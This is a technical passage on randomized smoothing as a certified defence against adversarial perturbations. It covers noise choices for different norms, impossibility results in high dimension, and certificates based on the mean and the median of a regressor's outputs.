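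Sun and colleagues recommend reporting the best certified accuracy at each radius across all noise levels, with the number of votes and α held fixed, as in the table above. A row reported this way usually combines results from several models. Carlini and colleagues' 71% at radius 0.5 comes from a model with 83% standard accuracy, and their 30% at radius 2 comes from one with 60%, so each model's standard accuracy belongs next to its certified accuracy.

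When the number of votes varies, they recommend publishing the whole distribution of estimated pA over the test set, measured with a large sample such as 100,000 votes. At a given σ, one model is better than another under any sampling budget if, for every p between 0.5 and 1, a larger share of its inputs has a pA of at least p. Readers can also use the distribution to work out the certified accuracy at any radius r, which is approximately the share of inputs whose correct class has a probability of at least Φ(r/σ).

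## Other norms and the limits in high dimension

Gaussian noise suits the ℓ2 norm because the overlap between a Gaussian and a shifted copy of it depends only on the ℓ2 length of the shift. Attacks are also commonly limited by the ℓ1 norm, which adds up the absolute changes to all pixel values, or the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single value. Smoothing works well for ℓ1 with the right noise, but for ℓ∞, the certified radius at a fixed noise level shrinks as the number of pixels grows.

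### Laplace and uniform noise for the ℓ1 norm

Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020), in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, give one formula that covers the usual cases. Suppose each pixel value gets independent noise from the same symmetric distribution, and the logarithm of its density is concave, which rules out heavy tails. Let F be the cumulative distribution function of the noise on one pixel. The smoothed classifier then keeps its class for every perturbation with ℓ1 norm below F⁻¹(pA), and pA alone cannot justify a larger radius. For noise with standard deviation σ, this gives:

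- Gaussian noise: r = σ Φ⁻¹(pA)
- Laplace noise: r = (σ/√2) · ln( 1 / (2(1 − pA)) )
- uniform noise: r = 2√3 · σ · (pA − ½)

The Gaussian formula for ℓ1 is the same as for ℓ2, because an attacker with an ℓ1 budget does best to change a single pixel, and the two norms are equal for such a change.

Uniform noise between −b and b, with b = √3σ, spreads the noisy copies evenly over a cube of side 2b around the input. If the attacker changes pixel value i by δᵢ, the cube shifts and a share |δᵢ|/(2b) of it leaves the old cube. When several values change, the share outside is at most the sum of these, ‖δ‖₁/(2b). The winning class's vote share pA falls by at most this amount, so the class keeps its majority as long as ‖δ‖₁ < 2b(pA − ½).

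At σ = 0.5 the ℓ1 radii are:

| pA | Gaussian | Laplace | Uniform |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.127 | 0.079 | 0.173 |
| 0.9 | 0.641 | 0.569 | 0.693 |
| 0.99 | 1.163 | 1.383 | 0.849 |

Uniform noise gives the largest certified ℓ1 radius when the vote is close, and Laplace noise does when the vote is nearly unanimous. In experiments, uniform noise performed clearly better. Using the best noise level at each radius, Yang and colleagues certified 49% of ImageNet images at ℓ1 radius 1 and 25% at radius 4 with uniform noise, compared with 40% and 14% with Laplace noise. On CIFAR-10 at radius 2, they certified 43% with uniform noise and 16% with Laplace noise.

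"Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes" also explains why a cube is a good shape for the noise. If a solid block of noise moves a short distance, the volume that leaves its old position is the distance times the area of the block's shadow in that direction. The best block has the smallest shadow in the attacker's worst direction. For ℓ1, the worst directions run along the pixel axes and the best shape is a cube. For ℓ2, the best shape is a ball. For ℓ∞, it is a complicated polytope, but a ball does nearly as well in high dimension. The same shapes minimise the surface energy of crystals, which George Wulff studied in 1901. The optimality proof covers only inputs where pA is barely above one half.

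Smoothing for ℓ1 can even be made deterministic. Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Improved, Deterministic Smoothing for L1 Certified Robustness*, replace added noise with random rounding. For each pixel value, they cut the number line into intervals of length 2b at a random offset and replace the value with the centre of its interval. A change of δᵢ can alter the rounded value only if a cut lies between the old and new values, which happens with probability at most |δᵢ|/(2b). These probabilities again sum to at most ‖δ‖₁/(2b), so the radius is the same as for uniform noise.

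This sum bounds the total even if the cuts for different pixels depend on each other, so a single random offset can set all the cuts. Because images have 256 levels per value, only finitely many offsets give different results. With cuts 4 apart on the 0-to-1 scale, there are 1,020 such offsets, and running f on all of them gives pA exactly. The certificate then has no failure probability, although it covers only perturbed images whose pixel levels are also whole numbers.

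### Dividing by √d for the ℓ∞ norm

If no pixel value changes by more than ε, then

‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + … + δ_d²) ≤ √(d·ε²) = ε√d.

If a perturbation changes each of the d input values by at most ε, its ℓ2 norm is at most ε√d, so an ℓ2 certificate of radius r covers every perturbation with ℓ∞ norm below r/√d. This is the largest ℓ∞ radius possible with Gaussian noise and only the class probabilities, because a perturbation that changes every value by exactly ε has ℓ2 norm ε√d.

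A 224 × 224 colour image has d = 150,528 and √d ≈ 388. Dividing by √d converts an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 to an ℓ∞ radius of 0.0013, or a third of one brightness level out of 255. Even an ℓ2 radius of 3 allows a change of less than two levels per value. For a CIFAR-10 image, √d is about 55, and an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 allows a change of 2.3 levels.

Researchers often study attacks that change every value by up to 8 levels. Certifying the larger image against these attacks requires an ℓ2 radius of 12.2. Even if all 100,000 votes were for the same class, σ would have to be at least 3.2, more than three times the full range of a pixel.

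### Three impossibility results

In 2020 three groups proved that no noise distribution suits ℓ∞ as naturally as Gaussian noise suits ℓ2, at least for certificates that use only class probabilities. Cohen and colleagues had hoped that other distributions would suit other norms this well.

Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, consider independent noise on each pixel value, from any symmetric, continuous distribution with standard deviation σ. If a certificate uses only pA and pB, and pA is at least one half, its ℓ∞ radius is at most

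( σ / (2√2 · √d) ) · ( 1/√(1 − pA) + 1/√pB ).

The proof uses a base classifier that depends only on the sum of all pixel values. The noise in this sum has standard deviation σ√d, but an attacker who adds ε to every value shifts the sum by εd. An ε of a few times σ/√d is therefore enough to change the smoothed classifier's prediction. For example, with two classes, Gaussian noise at σ = 0.5 and pA = 0.9, the prediction changes when a 224 × 224 image brightens by less than half of one 8-bit intensity level. Changing the shape of the noise distribution hardly helps, because a sum of many independent terms is close to Gaussian.

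At pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the limit is 2.24σ/√d and Gaussian noise already achieves 1.28σ/√d, so no noise of this kind can double the Gaussian radius at these values. Uniform noise in a cube is the best choice for ℓ1 but does much worse for ℓ∞, where its radius is below 2b/d for any pA and pB.

Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, drop the assumption of independence. They allow any noise distribution, provided every input gets the same one, and ask how large the noise must be. Suppose a gap pA − pB above some value γ guarantees ℓ∞ radius r for every possible base classifier. Then on at least 99% of the pixel values the variance of the noise is at least proportional to

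r² · d · (1 − γ) / γ²,

so its standard deviation has to grow with √d. They conclude that dividing an ℓ2 radius by √d is close to optimal.

The theorem gives the growth rate, but its constant is too small for the bound to be very informative about actual images. For perturbations of 8 levels on a 224 × 224 image with a gap of 0.5, the explicit bound requires a root-mean-square standard deviation of only 0.61 per value, whereas Gaussian noise needs about 18. Blum and colleagues did not try to optimise the constants.

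Yang and colleagues have the most general result, since their noise distribution may be different at every input. They consider two classes and a certificate that knows only pA, and impose two conditions:

1. If a class has a share of at least ½ + s at an input, it keeps at least ½ at every input within distance r.
2. For any two inputs at distance 1 or more, some base classifier has vote shares that differ by at least ℓ between them.

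The second condition excludes noise so heavy that it makes all inputs look alike. If s is below a fixed fraction of ℓ, then r is at most a constant times 1/√d in ℓ∞ distance. For ℓ1 and ℓ2, the limit is a constant independent of d. Certificates that bound the top two classes separately have the same limits. A method that made better use of the structure of many classes might avoid them.

| | Noise allowed | What the certificate knows | Consequence for ℓ∞ |
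|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | Independent, symmetric and continuous, the same for each value | pA and pB | Radius at most proportional to σ/√d |
| Blum and colleagues | Any distribution, the same at every input | The gap pA − pB | Noise must grow at least like √d for a fixed radius |
| Yang and colleagues | Any distribution, which may vary with the input | pA, for two classes | Radius at most proportional to 1/√d if inputs at distance 1 stay distinguishable |

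### Larger images tolerate more noise

These theorems don't require σ to stay fixed as images get larger, and Cohen and colleagues argue that it can grow. They show the same photograph at 56 × 56 and 224 × 224 pixels, both with noise at σ = 0.5, and the larger one is much easier to recognise.

Averaging explains the difference. If f first averages each 4 × 4 block of the larger image, it gets a 56 × 56 image, and the standard deviation of the noise falls from 0.5 to 0.125. This makes f as accurate as a small-image classifier at σ = 0.125, but the certificate still uses σ = 0.5. At pA = 0.9, the ℓ2 radius is therefore 0.64 for the larger image and 0.16 for the smaller one. The ℓ∞ radius is 0.00165 at both sizes because the factor of four in σ cancels the factor of four in √d.

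If a larger image only shows the same scene in finer detail, the ℓ2 radius can grow with √d, so the ℓ∞ radius need not shrink. This is compatible with Kumar and colleagues' bound, which is proportional to σ, and with Blum and colleagues' result, which requires the noise to grow at this rate.

It also shows that Yang and colleagues' second condition, which they call very mild, is stronger than it looks. Two images have ℓ∞ distance 1 even if they differ in a single pixel value, from black to white, and a classifier of photographs never needs to separate such a pair. Two images that differ by the full range in 1% of their 150,528 values are 39 apart in ℓ2 norm. With noise at σ = 20, the best statistical test still distinguishes them correctly 83% of the time. That noise level would certify an ℓ∞ radius of 8 levels at pA = 0.75. However, telling two known images apart is far easier than recognising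 a panda, and no network comes close to working at σ = 20.

In practice, larger images have not brought proportionally larger radii. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing*, observe that certified ℓ2 radii are similar across datasets with very different image sizes. If radii grew with √d, ImageNet's would be seven times those of CIFAR-10, so a radius of 0.5 on CIFAR-10 would correspond to 3.5 on ImageNet. In the 2019 results, 43% of CIFAR-10 images had a certificate at radius 0.5, but only 12% of ImageNet images had one at radius 3. The comparison is not quite fair, because distinguishing 1,000 classes takes finer detail than distinguishing ten.

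### Adding the gradient

For a given pA, the vote share at x is steepest when f is the worst-case half-space. If the measured gradient is smaller than in that case, f cannot be that half-space and the certified radius can be larger. In 2020, Mohapatra and colleagues (*Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing*) and Levine and colleagues (*Tight Second-Order Certificates for Randomized Smoothing*) developed certificates from this idea. Levine and colleagues call theirs second-order because the vote share and its gradient together also limit the vote share's curvature.

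The gain is largest when the gradient is zero in every direction. The worst classifier consistent with that gradient and pA returns "panda" between two parallel planes at equal distances from x, and another class outside them. The certified radius increases from 1.28σ to 1.64σ at pA = 0.9, and from 2.33σ to 2.58σ at pA = 0.99. For the earlier classifier on the number line, whose true radius is infinite, it increases from 0.1 to 0.43.

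This does not remove the √d from the ℓ∞ radius. The two planes can be perpendicular to the direction in which every pixel brightens equally, so the attack on the sum of pixel values still works. The user also has to estimate the size of a gradient with d components from noisy samples. Li and colleagues report that gradient methods bring a relatively marginal improvement in practice and take many samples.

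Yang and colleagues mention a "full-information" method by Dvijotham and colleagues, which computes many statistics of the base classifier. It enlarges the certified radius but is about 100 times slower than methods that use only pA.

### Sampling from a second noise distribution

Double sampling measures one more probability. Besides the share of votes for the winning class under the smoothing noise, it measures the share under a second distribution that contains only the shorter noise vectors. The prediction still comes from the first distribution, and the second only helps the proof. The procedure is:

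1. Draw noisy copies from the smoothing distribution and bound the winning class's probability pA.
2. Draw more copies from the same distribution cut off at length T, and bound the winning class's probability qA among those.
3. For a perturbation δ, consider all base classifiers that have both probabilities at x, and find the one that gives the winning class the fewest votes at x + δ.
4. Return the largest radius within which even this classifier keeps a majority for the winning class.

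Step 3 extends the Neyman–Pearson argument. The worst-case classifier compares the density of the shifted noise with a weighted sum of the two known densities, instead of a multiple of a single density. A numerical search finds the weights that reproduce pA and qA.

The second probability helps when f makes its mistakes mostly on longer noise vectors. The half-space makes mistakes on one side of x at nearly every length, so a value of qA close to 1 rules it out. But ordinary Gaussian noise leaves little to compare, because in high dimension almost all its vectors have nearly the same length. Li and colleagues therefore smooth with a generalised Gaussian, whose density is proportional to

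‖η‖₂^(−2k) · exp( −‖η‖₂² / (2σ′²) ), with σ′² = σ²d / (d − 2k).

The extra factor spreads the lengths out, and the choice of σ′ keeps the average squared length at σ²d.

Take k = d/2 − 1. The squared length divided by σ²d then follows an exponential distribution with mean 1, so about 63% of the noise vectors are shorter than T = σ√d. Suppose f returns "panda" on all of these. In high dimension nearly every noise vector is almost perpendicular to δ, so moving the input by δ adds about ‖δ‖₂² to a noisy copy's squared distance from x. The share of copies that stay within T of x is then about

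1 − exp( −1 + ‖δ‖₂² / (σ²d) ),

which is above one half as long as ‖δ‖₂ is below about 0.55σ√d. The radius grows with √d, so the corresponding ℓ∞ radius does not shrink.

Li and colleagues prove a weaker but rigorous version. If f makes essentially no mistakes on noise shorter than T, double sampling certifies an ℓ2 radius of at least 0.02σ√d once d is large enough. For a 224 × 224 image at σ = 0.5 this would be 3.9, about twice the most that ordinary smoothing can certify from 100,000 votes. This does not contradict the impossibility theorems, because the certificate uses information beyond pA.

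The assumption is very strong, though. Here T is about 194, and two photographs whose values differ by 0.3 on average (root mean square) are only 116 apart. So f would have to return "panda" on other photographs within T of the panda, and on almost everything near them. Random noise practically never lands near another photograph, so sampled votes can look perfect even if the assumption is false. The certificates remain valid without it, since they rely on confidence bounds for pA and qA, but the guaranteed growth with √d depends on it.

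In experiments on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet with the usual 100,000 samples, Li and colleagues report consistently larger radii than the standard certificate. With 200,000 to 800,000 samples, they report the increase their theory predicts.

They also prove that, in a two-class problem, one extra probability is enough in principle to certify the exact robust radius. The second distribution would have to cover exactly the region where f returns one of the classes, and nobody knows that region for a neural network.

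### Restricting the inputs

Another way to reduce the dimension is to remove directions that carry little information. *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness* (2023) smooths the classifier in a low-dimensional space. Suppose f takes as input only the projection of the image onto a few directions, and the user adds noise to that projection. Only the projection of a perturbation can then affect the output, so the certified set is the ordinary ball extended without limit along the removed directions. This can make its volume far larger.

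The attacker can still change the image along the directions that remain, so the shortest successful attack need not get longer. For ℓ∞ attacks, adding ε to every value still produces a shift of ε√d if overall brightness is one of those directions, as it must be for any method that keeps a coarse version of the image. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) also smooths in lower-dimensional space, but claims a tight ℓ2 radius for the original image.

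As with the confidence filter described earlier, discarding noisy copies that fall outside a feasible set makes the usual formula unsafe unless the discarded copies still count in the total. Counting them can make the radius very small when most copies are discarded. Khilji and colleagues show how knowledge of the set's shape can recover much of the lost radius.

In one example, the input has two coordinates and σ is 1. The filter keeps only noisy copies whose second coordinate lies between 0.9 and 1 or between −1 and −0.9, and each band has its own class. At the input (0, −0.1), the filter keeps about 5% of the copies, and 55% of those are in the lower band. By symmetry, the winning class changes when the second coordinate reaches 0, so the true radius is 0.1. Applying the usual formula to the kept copies alone gives 0.119, which is too large. Computing the vote shares over all copies, including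 the discarded ones, gives a valid radius of 0.041.

The better certificate uses the fact that the second coordinate of every surviving copy lies between −1 and 1. Its variance therefore never exceeds 1, the variance of the original noise, wherever the input moves. This limits how quickly the distribution of surviving copies diverges from the distribution at the original input. A divergence bound like those behind the earlier certificates then applies directly to the surviving votes and gives a valid radius of 0.095. For an image classifier with a similar filter, tested on CIFAR-10.2 (a newer test set in the style of CIFAR-10), this approach certified more images than counting the discarded copies did, without extra runs of f. The gain is over other certificates for the same filtered classifier, and the example does not show that filtering makes an ordinary smoothed classifier more robust.

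## What a certificate can say when the output is a number

A regressor is a model that returns a number instead of a class, such as a person's age from a photograph of their face or a camera's position from a picture it took. Smoothing can still query a regressor on noisy copies of an input, but the answers might be 49.3, 51.8 and 50.2. Almost no two answers match, so there is no winner, runner-up or top-class probability. In *RS-Reg*, Rekavandi, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2024) point out that certification by majority vote does not apply here, and they start by defining what robustness should mean for a regressor.

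In classification, the vote can also shift without changing the prediction, as when an attacker reduces the share for "panda" from 90% to 60%. A summary of continuous outputs usually changes a little with every change to the input, so a certificate that required exactly the same output would have a radius of zero almost everywhere.

The user therefore has to choose an output tolerance τ, the largest change in the output that still counts as acceptable. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized α-Smoothing for Regression Models* (Rekavandi, Farokhi and colleagues, 2024) suggests that a user might accept 0.5 m for a system that locates a camera in a scene of 100 m × 100 m. There is no mathematical reason to prefer that value to 0.1 m or 5 m. A larger τ gives a larger certified radius, so a regressor's radius means little unless τ is reported with it.

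### A nearly linear regressor

Suppose a regressor f returns 50 at the input x and is linear around it. Its output rises by 8 per unit of distance in the steepest direction and does not change in perpendicular directions. The developer has declared an output range of 0 to 100 and clips anything outside it. The noise level is σ = 0.25 and the tolerance is τ = 2.

Only the noise along the steepest direction affects the output. It has standard deviation 0.25, so the noisy outputs have standard deviation 8 × 0.25 = 2, and 99.7% of them lie between 44 and 56. Clipping starts at a distance of 6.25 from x, or 25 standard deviations of the noise, so we can ignore it.

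The average of the noisy outputs at x is 50. The attacker's best perturbation points in the steepest direction and moves the average by 8 times the perturbation's norm. The average therefore stays within 2 of its original value for perturbations of norm up to 2/8 = 0.25. An ideal certificate would return this true radius.

### Stable, acceptable or correct

The closest counterpart to the classification certificate is a guarantee that the smoothed output stays in an interval around its original value:

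|g(x + δ) − g(x)| ≤ τ for every δ with ‖δ‖₂ ≤ r.

Zhang and Frank (2026) certify this form in *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression*. Because g is the exact summary over the noise, the statement involves no probability, but the user must still use samples to estimate the quantities that determine r. In the example, the statement holds for r up to 0.25.

A probabilistic guarantee applies to an output that is still random, such as the output of a single run of f on a noisy input. The user chooses an accepted range and a probability P, and the certificate guarantees that the output falls in the range with probability at least P under every perturbation up to norm r. Whether the output falls in the range is a yes-or-no question, as in classification, but one half is no longer a natural threshold because the user may need outputs to be acceptable 90% or 99% of the time.

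In the example, a single noisy output has a 68% probability of lying between 48 and 52 before any attack. A perturbation of norm 0.25 in the steepest direction moves the average output to 52 and lowers that probability to 48%. The average is then still within its tolerance, although most individual outputs are unacceptable. A user who asks for P = 0.9 gets no certificate for single outputs even at radius zero, because the probability there is only 68%.

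The average output can also be unacceptable even when most individual outputs are acceptable. For example, if f returns an acceptable value of 50 on 99% of noisy copies and a million on the rest, the average is about 10,050.

Neither guarantee is about the truth. If the true value in the example is 53, a certificate that the average stays between 48 and 52 is a certificate that it stays wrong by at least 1. For a classifier, a correct prediction that cannot change is also correct under attack, but for a regressor the errors add up. If the prediction is e away from the true value y and can move by up to τ, then

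|g(x + δ) − y| ≤ e + τ.

Zhang and Frank test a network that predicts the angle of a rotated digit, with a tolerance of 10°. They define certified accuracy at radius r as the share of test images whose prediction is within 10° of the true angle and whose certified radius is at least r. This score sensibly combines accuracy and stability, but unlike certified accuracy for classifiers, it is not a lower bound on accuracy under attack. A prediction that starts 10° off and moves another 10° under attack ends up 20° off, yet the image still counts towards the score. To guarantee a final error of at most 10°, one must certify each test image for a tolerance of 10° − e, where e is the prediction's error before the attack. Computing e requires a labelled test set.

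In *Detection as Regression*, Chiang, Kumar and colleagues (2020) compare the attacked output with the truth. They work with object detectors, which draw a box around each object in a picture. They bound how far an attacker can move each side of a predicted box, then count the box as certifiably correct only if the worst box within those bounds still overlaps the true box enough.

### Which output to centre on

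The accepted range can also be centred on different values. Both papers by Rekavandi and colleagues define robustness with the range centred on the true value y. But y is unknown for a new input, and they say in the text that the user sets the range around f(x), the base model's output on the clean input.

Zhang and Frank object that the deployed model is g, not f, and that the two can differ. Suppose f curves upwards very slightly around x, so that

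f(z) = 50 + 0.01 · ‖z − x‖₂².

A CIFAR-10-sized image has 3,072 values, so noise at σ = 0.25 has an average squared length of 192. The average output is therefore 51.9, although f(x) is 50. If the accepted interval extends 2 either side of f(x), the average is already only about 0.1 below the upper limit before any attack.

They add that centring the earlier methods on the smoothed prediction instead would invalidate the guarantees. That claim seems too strong for the basic probabilistic certificate, which works for any accepted range fixed before the outputs are counted. A user could estimate g(x) from one set of noisy copies, fix the range around the estimate, and count acceptable outputs in a fresh set. CERTIFY likewise guesses the winning class from one set of noisy copies and counts the votes for it in another.

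### The mean of the noisy outputs

The obvious replacement for the vote is the average:

g(x) = E[ f(x + η) ], where η ~ N(0, σ²I).

*RS-Reg* uses averaging, and so does *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction* (2026), which applies it to models that predict how traffic participants will move. Averaging is attractive because it evens out places where f changes steeply, without any retraining. For a linear f, the average is f(x), so smoothing doesn't reduce accuracy.

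For other functions, the mean can be a value that f never returns. Chiang and colleagues call this blurring. If noise makes a detector switch between an object on the left of the picture and one on the right, the average box lies between them and may contain no object.

To get a certificate, recall the speed limit of Salman and colleagues, which applies to the Gaussian average of any function with values between 0 and 1. Chiang and colleagues extend it to a regressor with outputs between l and u by rescaling. The function

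h(z) = ( f(z) − l ) / ( u − l )

lies between 0 and 1, and its average over the noise is (g(x) − l)/(u − l). Call this average p; it is the position of g(x) within the range, as a fraction. By the speed limit, Φ⁻¹(p) changes by at most ‖δ‖₂/σ under a perturbation δ. Undoing the rescaling gives

l + (u − l) · Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ ) ≤ g(x + δ) ≤ l + (u − l) · Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) + ‖δ‖₂/σ ).

For the nearly linear regressor, p = 0.5 and Φ⁻¹(p) = 0. At a perturbation of norm 0.25, which equals σ, the certified bounds on the average are 100 · Φ(−1) ≈ 15.9 and 100 · Φ(1) ≈ 84.1. The attacker can actually move the average only within the range 48 to 52.

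To find the certified radius for τ = 2, set the upper limit equal to 52. This gives

r = σ · Φ⁻¹(0.52) = 0.25 × 0.050 ≈ 0.0125,

and the lower limit gives the same value by symmetry. The certificate covers one twentieth of the true radius.

The bound is tight. Consider a regressor that returns 0 on one side of a plane through x and 100 on the other. Its average at x is also 50, and a perturbation of norm 0.25 across the plane raises the average to exactly 84.1. Since the bound uses only g(x), l and u, it has to allow for this regressor. A few noisy outputs would be enough to rule this regressor out, because they cluster around 50 and it returns only 0 or 100.

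### How the declared range sets the radius

Near the middle of the range, the certified radius is approximately

r ≈ 2.5 · σ · τ / (u − l),

so it is inversely proportional to the width of the declared range. The slope of f does not appear. The next table keeps the same regressor and the same noise and changes only the range:

| Declared range | Limits on the average at norm 0.25 | Certified radius for τ = 2 |
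|---|---|---|
| 45 to 55 | 46.6 to 53.4 | 0.131 |
| 40 to 60 | 43.2 to 56.8 | 0.063 |
| 0 to 100 | 15.9 to 84.1 | 0.0125 |
| −450 to 550 | −291 to 391 | 0.00125 |
| True values | 48 to 52 | 0.25 |

Rekavandi and colleagues defend the assumption of bounded outputs in *RS-Reg* by arguing that quantities such as a location, an angle or an income have natural limits in most applications, and that a developer can always clip the outputs. Both points are true, but the natural limits are usually much wider than the tolerance. Clipping to between 45 and 55 would make the radius here ten times larger, but it would ruin every prediction for inputs whose true value is 20 or 90.

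The user also cannot choose a narrow range separately for each input, for instance by clipping outputs to within 5 of the average at x. The same rule would select a different range at x + δ, and therefore a different smoothed model, which the certificate at x does not cover. Choosing σ separately for each input causes the same problem.

Adding more noise does not solve the problem either. The radius grows in proportion to σ as long as the average stays at 50, but a radius of 0.25 would require σ = 5. For an image with pixel values from 0 to 1, that is five times a pixel's full range, and no real network stays nearly linear over such distances.

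The bound also depends on where in the range the output lies. If the same regressor returns 5 at another input, with the same slope and spread of noisy outputs, the certified radius there is about 0.042, more than three times the radius where it returns 50. Chiang and colleagues observe that this dependence gives tighter bounds to boxes near the edges of a picture than to boxes in the middle, although nothing suggests that detectors are more stable near the edges.

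### Why unbounded outputs leave no certificate

If the range is infinite, the mean alone cannot give a bound. For any mean m, any nonzero perturbation δ and any shift s, we can build a regressor whose mean is m at x and m + s at x + δ.

Draw a plane perpendicular to δ, and let A be the region beyond it in the direction of δ. A noisy copy of x falls in A with some probability q, and a noisy copy of x + δ falls in A with a higher probability q′. Now let f return m − Kq outside A and m − Kq + K inside it. The averages are

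g(x) = m − Kq + Kq = m,

g(x + δ) = m − Kq + Kq′ = m + K(q′ − q).

Since q′ is greater than q and K can be any number, the shift can have any size and either sign. The certified radius is therefore zero for every τ.

Region A can be so far from x that sampling will almost never find it. If the nearly linear regressor is not clipped and the plane is at distance 1.5 from x, which is 6σ, about one noisy copy in a billion falls beyond the plane. Adding 350 million to the output there and subtracting 0.35 everywhere keeps the average at 50. A user who draws 100,000 noisy copies of x has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of seeing even one of the huge outputs. But a perturbation of norm 0.25 can make them about 290 times more frequent and raise the true average by 100, in addition to the 2 that comes from the slope.

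Bounding the outputs on only one side does not help much. Suppose outputs cannot be negative, as with a price. Let f return 0 everywhere except beyond the same plane, where it returns about 51 billion, so that the average at x is again 50. The same perturbation raises the average to about 14,500. Moving the plane further out and increasing the value beyond it can make the new average arbitrarily large.

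To give a finite bound, the certificate has to rule out these absurd regressors, and knowing the mean is not enough to do so. Chiang and colleagues give the example of a regressor whose outputs under noise follow a standard normal distribution. Although these outputs are very well behaved, the bound from the mean is still infinite in both directions.

Zhang and Frank explain the failure differently. Adding a constant to f raises the averages at x and x + δ by the same amount, so when the outputs are unbounded, g(x) gives no information about the difference between the two averages. A certificate needs a measure of how much the outputs vary, and Zhang and Frank use the variance. In the example with the huge outputs, the true standard deviation at x is about 11,000 instead of 2.

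### One output can move the average anywhere

In practice the user averages a finite number of noisy outputs. In robust statistics, which studies estimates that remain usable when some of the data are badly wrong, the breakdown point of an estimate is the share of the data that one must corrupt to move the estimate arbitrarily far. The mean has a breakdown point of zero, because corrupting a single value is enough, however large the sample is. Both papers by Rekavandi and colleagues cite this weakness of averaging, and *RS-Reg* contrasts it with the majority vote, which tolerates wrong votes as long as they remain a minority.

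If 10,000 outputs are near 50, changing one of them to 20,050 moves the average by 2, which is the whole tolerance. If outputs must stay between 0 and 100, one output can move the average by at most 50/10,000 = 0.005, so 400 of them would have to jump from 50 to 100 to move it by 2. The declared range thus limits the effect of each output, as the vote did by counting every wrong answer once.

Drawing more samples makes the estimate of g(x) more precise but does not limit how far g can move. *RS-Reg* includes a theorem that, for very large samples, the average of the noisy outputs at x + δ is approximately normal if their variance is finite. This would give the probability that the average is acceptable, but only if the mean and variance at the attacked input were known. Both depend on the unknown δ, and Rekavandi and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem gives no limit on the perturbation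 without further assumptions.

Even with bounded outputs, sampling error leaves less of the tolerance for the attack. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on the error of an average, depends only on the range and the sample size. For outputs between 0 and 100 and a failure probability of 0.001, it allows an error of 1.95 with 10,000 samples and 0.62 with 100,000. The averages at x and at x + δ can each be off by that much, so with 100,000 samples only 0.77 of the tolerance of 2 remains, and the certified radius for the averages the user sees falls from 0.0125 to about 0.005. Inequalities that also use the observed spread of the outputs reduce the sampling error to less than 0.1 here, but they don't remove the factor of twenty between 0.0125 and the true radius, which comes from the bound on the mean itself.

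## Certifying the median instead of the mean

The certificate for the mean covered only a twentieth of the nearly linear regressor's true radius. Chiang and colleagues get a better bound by replacing the mean with the median, the value with half the noisy outputs on either side. They compute their certificate from the percentiles of the noisy outputs, so it doesn't require an output range.

### Percentiles of the noisy outputs

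For a share p between 0 and 1, let h_p(x) be the output value y at which

P( f(x + η) ≤ y ) = p, where η ~ N(0, σ²I).

The smoothed model returns the median, g(x) = h_0.5(x). The noisy outputs of the nearly linear regressor are centred on 50 with a standard deviation of 2. Their median is therefore 50, and their 84.1st percentile, one standard deviation higher, is 52.

If f returns only a few distinct values, the probability that it returns at most y on a noisy copy may not equal p for any y, or may equal p over a whole interval. For upper limits, Chiang and colleagues therefore use the smallest y for which this probability is at least p. For lower limits, they use the point up to which it stays at or below p. Suppose f returns 10 on 60% of noisy copies and 20 on the rest. Both definitions give a median of 10, whereas the mean is 14, a value that f never returns.

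### Why percentiles limit the attacker

For any threshold T, the share of noisy copies on which f returns T or less is a Gaussian average of a function with values 0 and 1. By the Lipschitz bound on such averages, a perturbation δ changes Φ⁻¹ of this share by at most ‖δ‖₂/σ.

Now let T be the percentile Φ(r/σ) of the noisy outputs at the clean input x. The share of outputs at or below T is then at least Φ(r/σ), so Φ⁻¹ of the share is at least r/σ. A perturbation of norm below r lowers this by less than r/σ, so it stays above 0 and the share stays above one half. More than half of the noisy outputs at x + δ are therefore T or less, and the median there cannot exceed T. The same argument from below gives the lower limit, so

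h_Φ(−r/σ)(x) ≤ g(x + δ) ≤ h_Φ(r/σ)(x) for every δ with ‖δ‖₂ < r.

For a smoothed model that returns some other percentile p, the limits are the percentiles Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) ± r/σ).

For the nearly linear regressor at σ = 0.25, the limits are:

| r | Percentiles | Limits on the median | Limits on the mean, range 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 30.9% and 69.1% | 49 to 51 | 30.9 to 69.1 |
| 0.25 | 15.9% and 84.1% | 48 to 52 | 15.9 to 84.1 |
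| 0.5 | 2.3% and 97.7% | 46 to 54 | 2.3 to 97.7 |

With a tolerance of τ = 2, the certified radius for the median is 0.25, which is the true radius. The two radii match for any linear f. If f has slope L, its noisy outputs have standard deviation Lσ, so the percentile Φ(r/σ) lies exactly Lr above the median at every noise level. The limits are also exact for a curved f that depends only on the input's position along one direction and never decreases in that direction.

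For other functions, the limits depend on how tightly the noisy outputs cluster around the median. In Chiang and colleagues' example, the noisy outputs follow a standard normal distribution. The median then stays within ‖δ‖₂/σ of 0, whereas the mean gives no finite bound.

Rare extreme outputs also have little effect on the certificate. If a regressor returns 50 on 99% of noisy copies and a million on the rest, its median is 50, and the upper limit stays at 50 until Φ(r/σ) passes 0.99, which happens at r = 0.58 for σ = 0.25. Beyond that radius the certificate must allow for a median of a million, because an attacker might be able to move the input to where most outputs are a million. The regressor with 350 million behind a distant plane, for which the mean alone gave no certificate, has a median of 49.65 and limits of 47.65 and 51.65 at r = 0.25.

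The proof uses only one property of Gaussian noise, which is its limit on how much a perturbation can change a probability. *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Group Equivariant Tasks* (2023) explains that median smoothing also works with other noise distributions if one substitutes their limits. For example, with uniform noise between −b and b, a perturbation δ changes any probability by at most ‖δ‖₁/(2b), so the median stays between the percentiles ½ − r/(2b) and ½ + r/(2b) for every perturbation with ℓ1 norm below r.

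### Choosing ranks in a sorted sample

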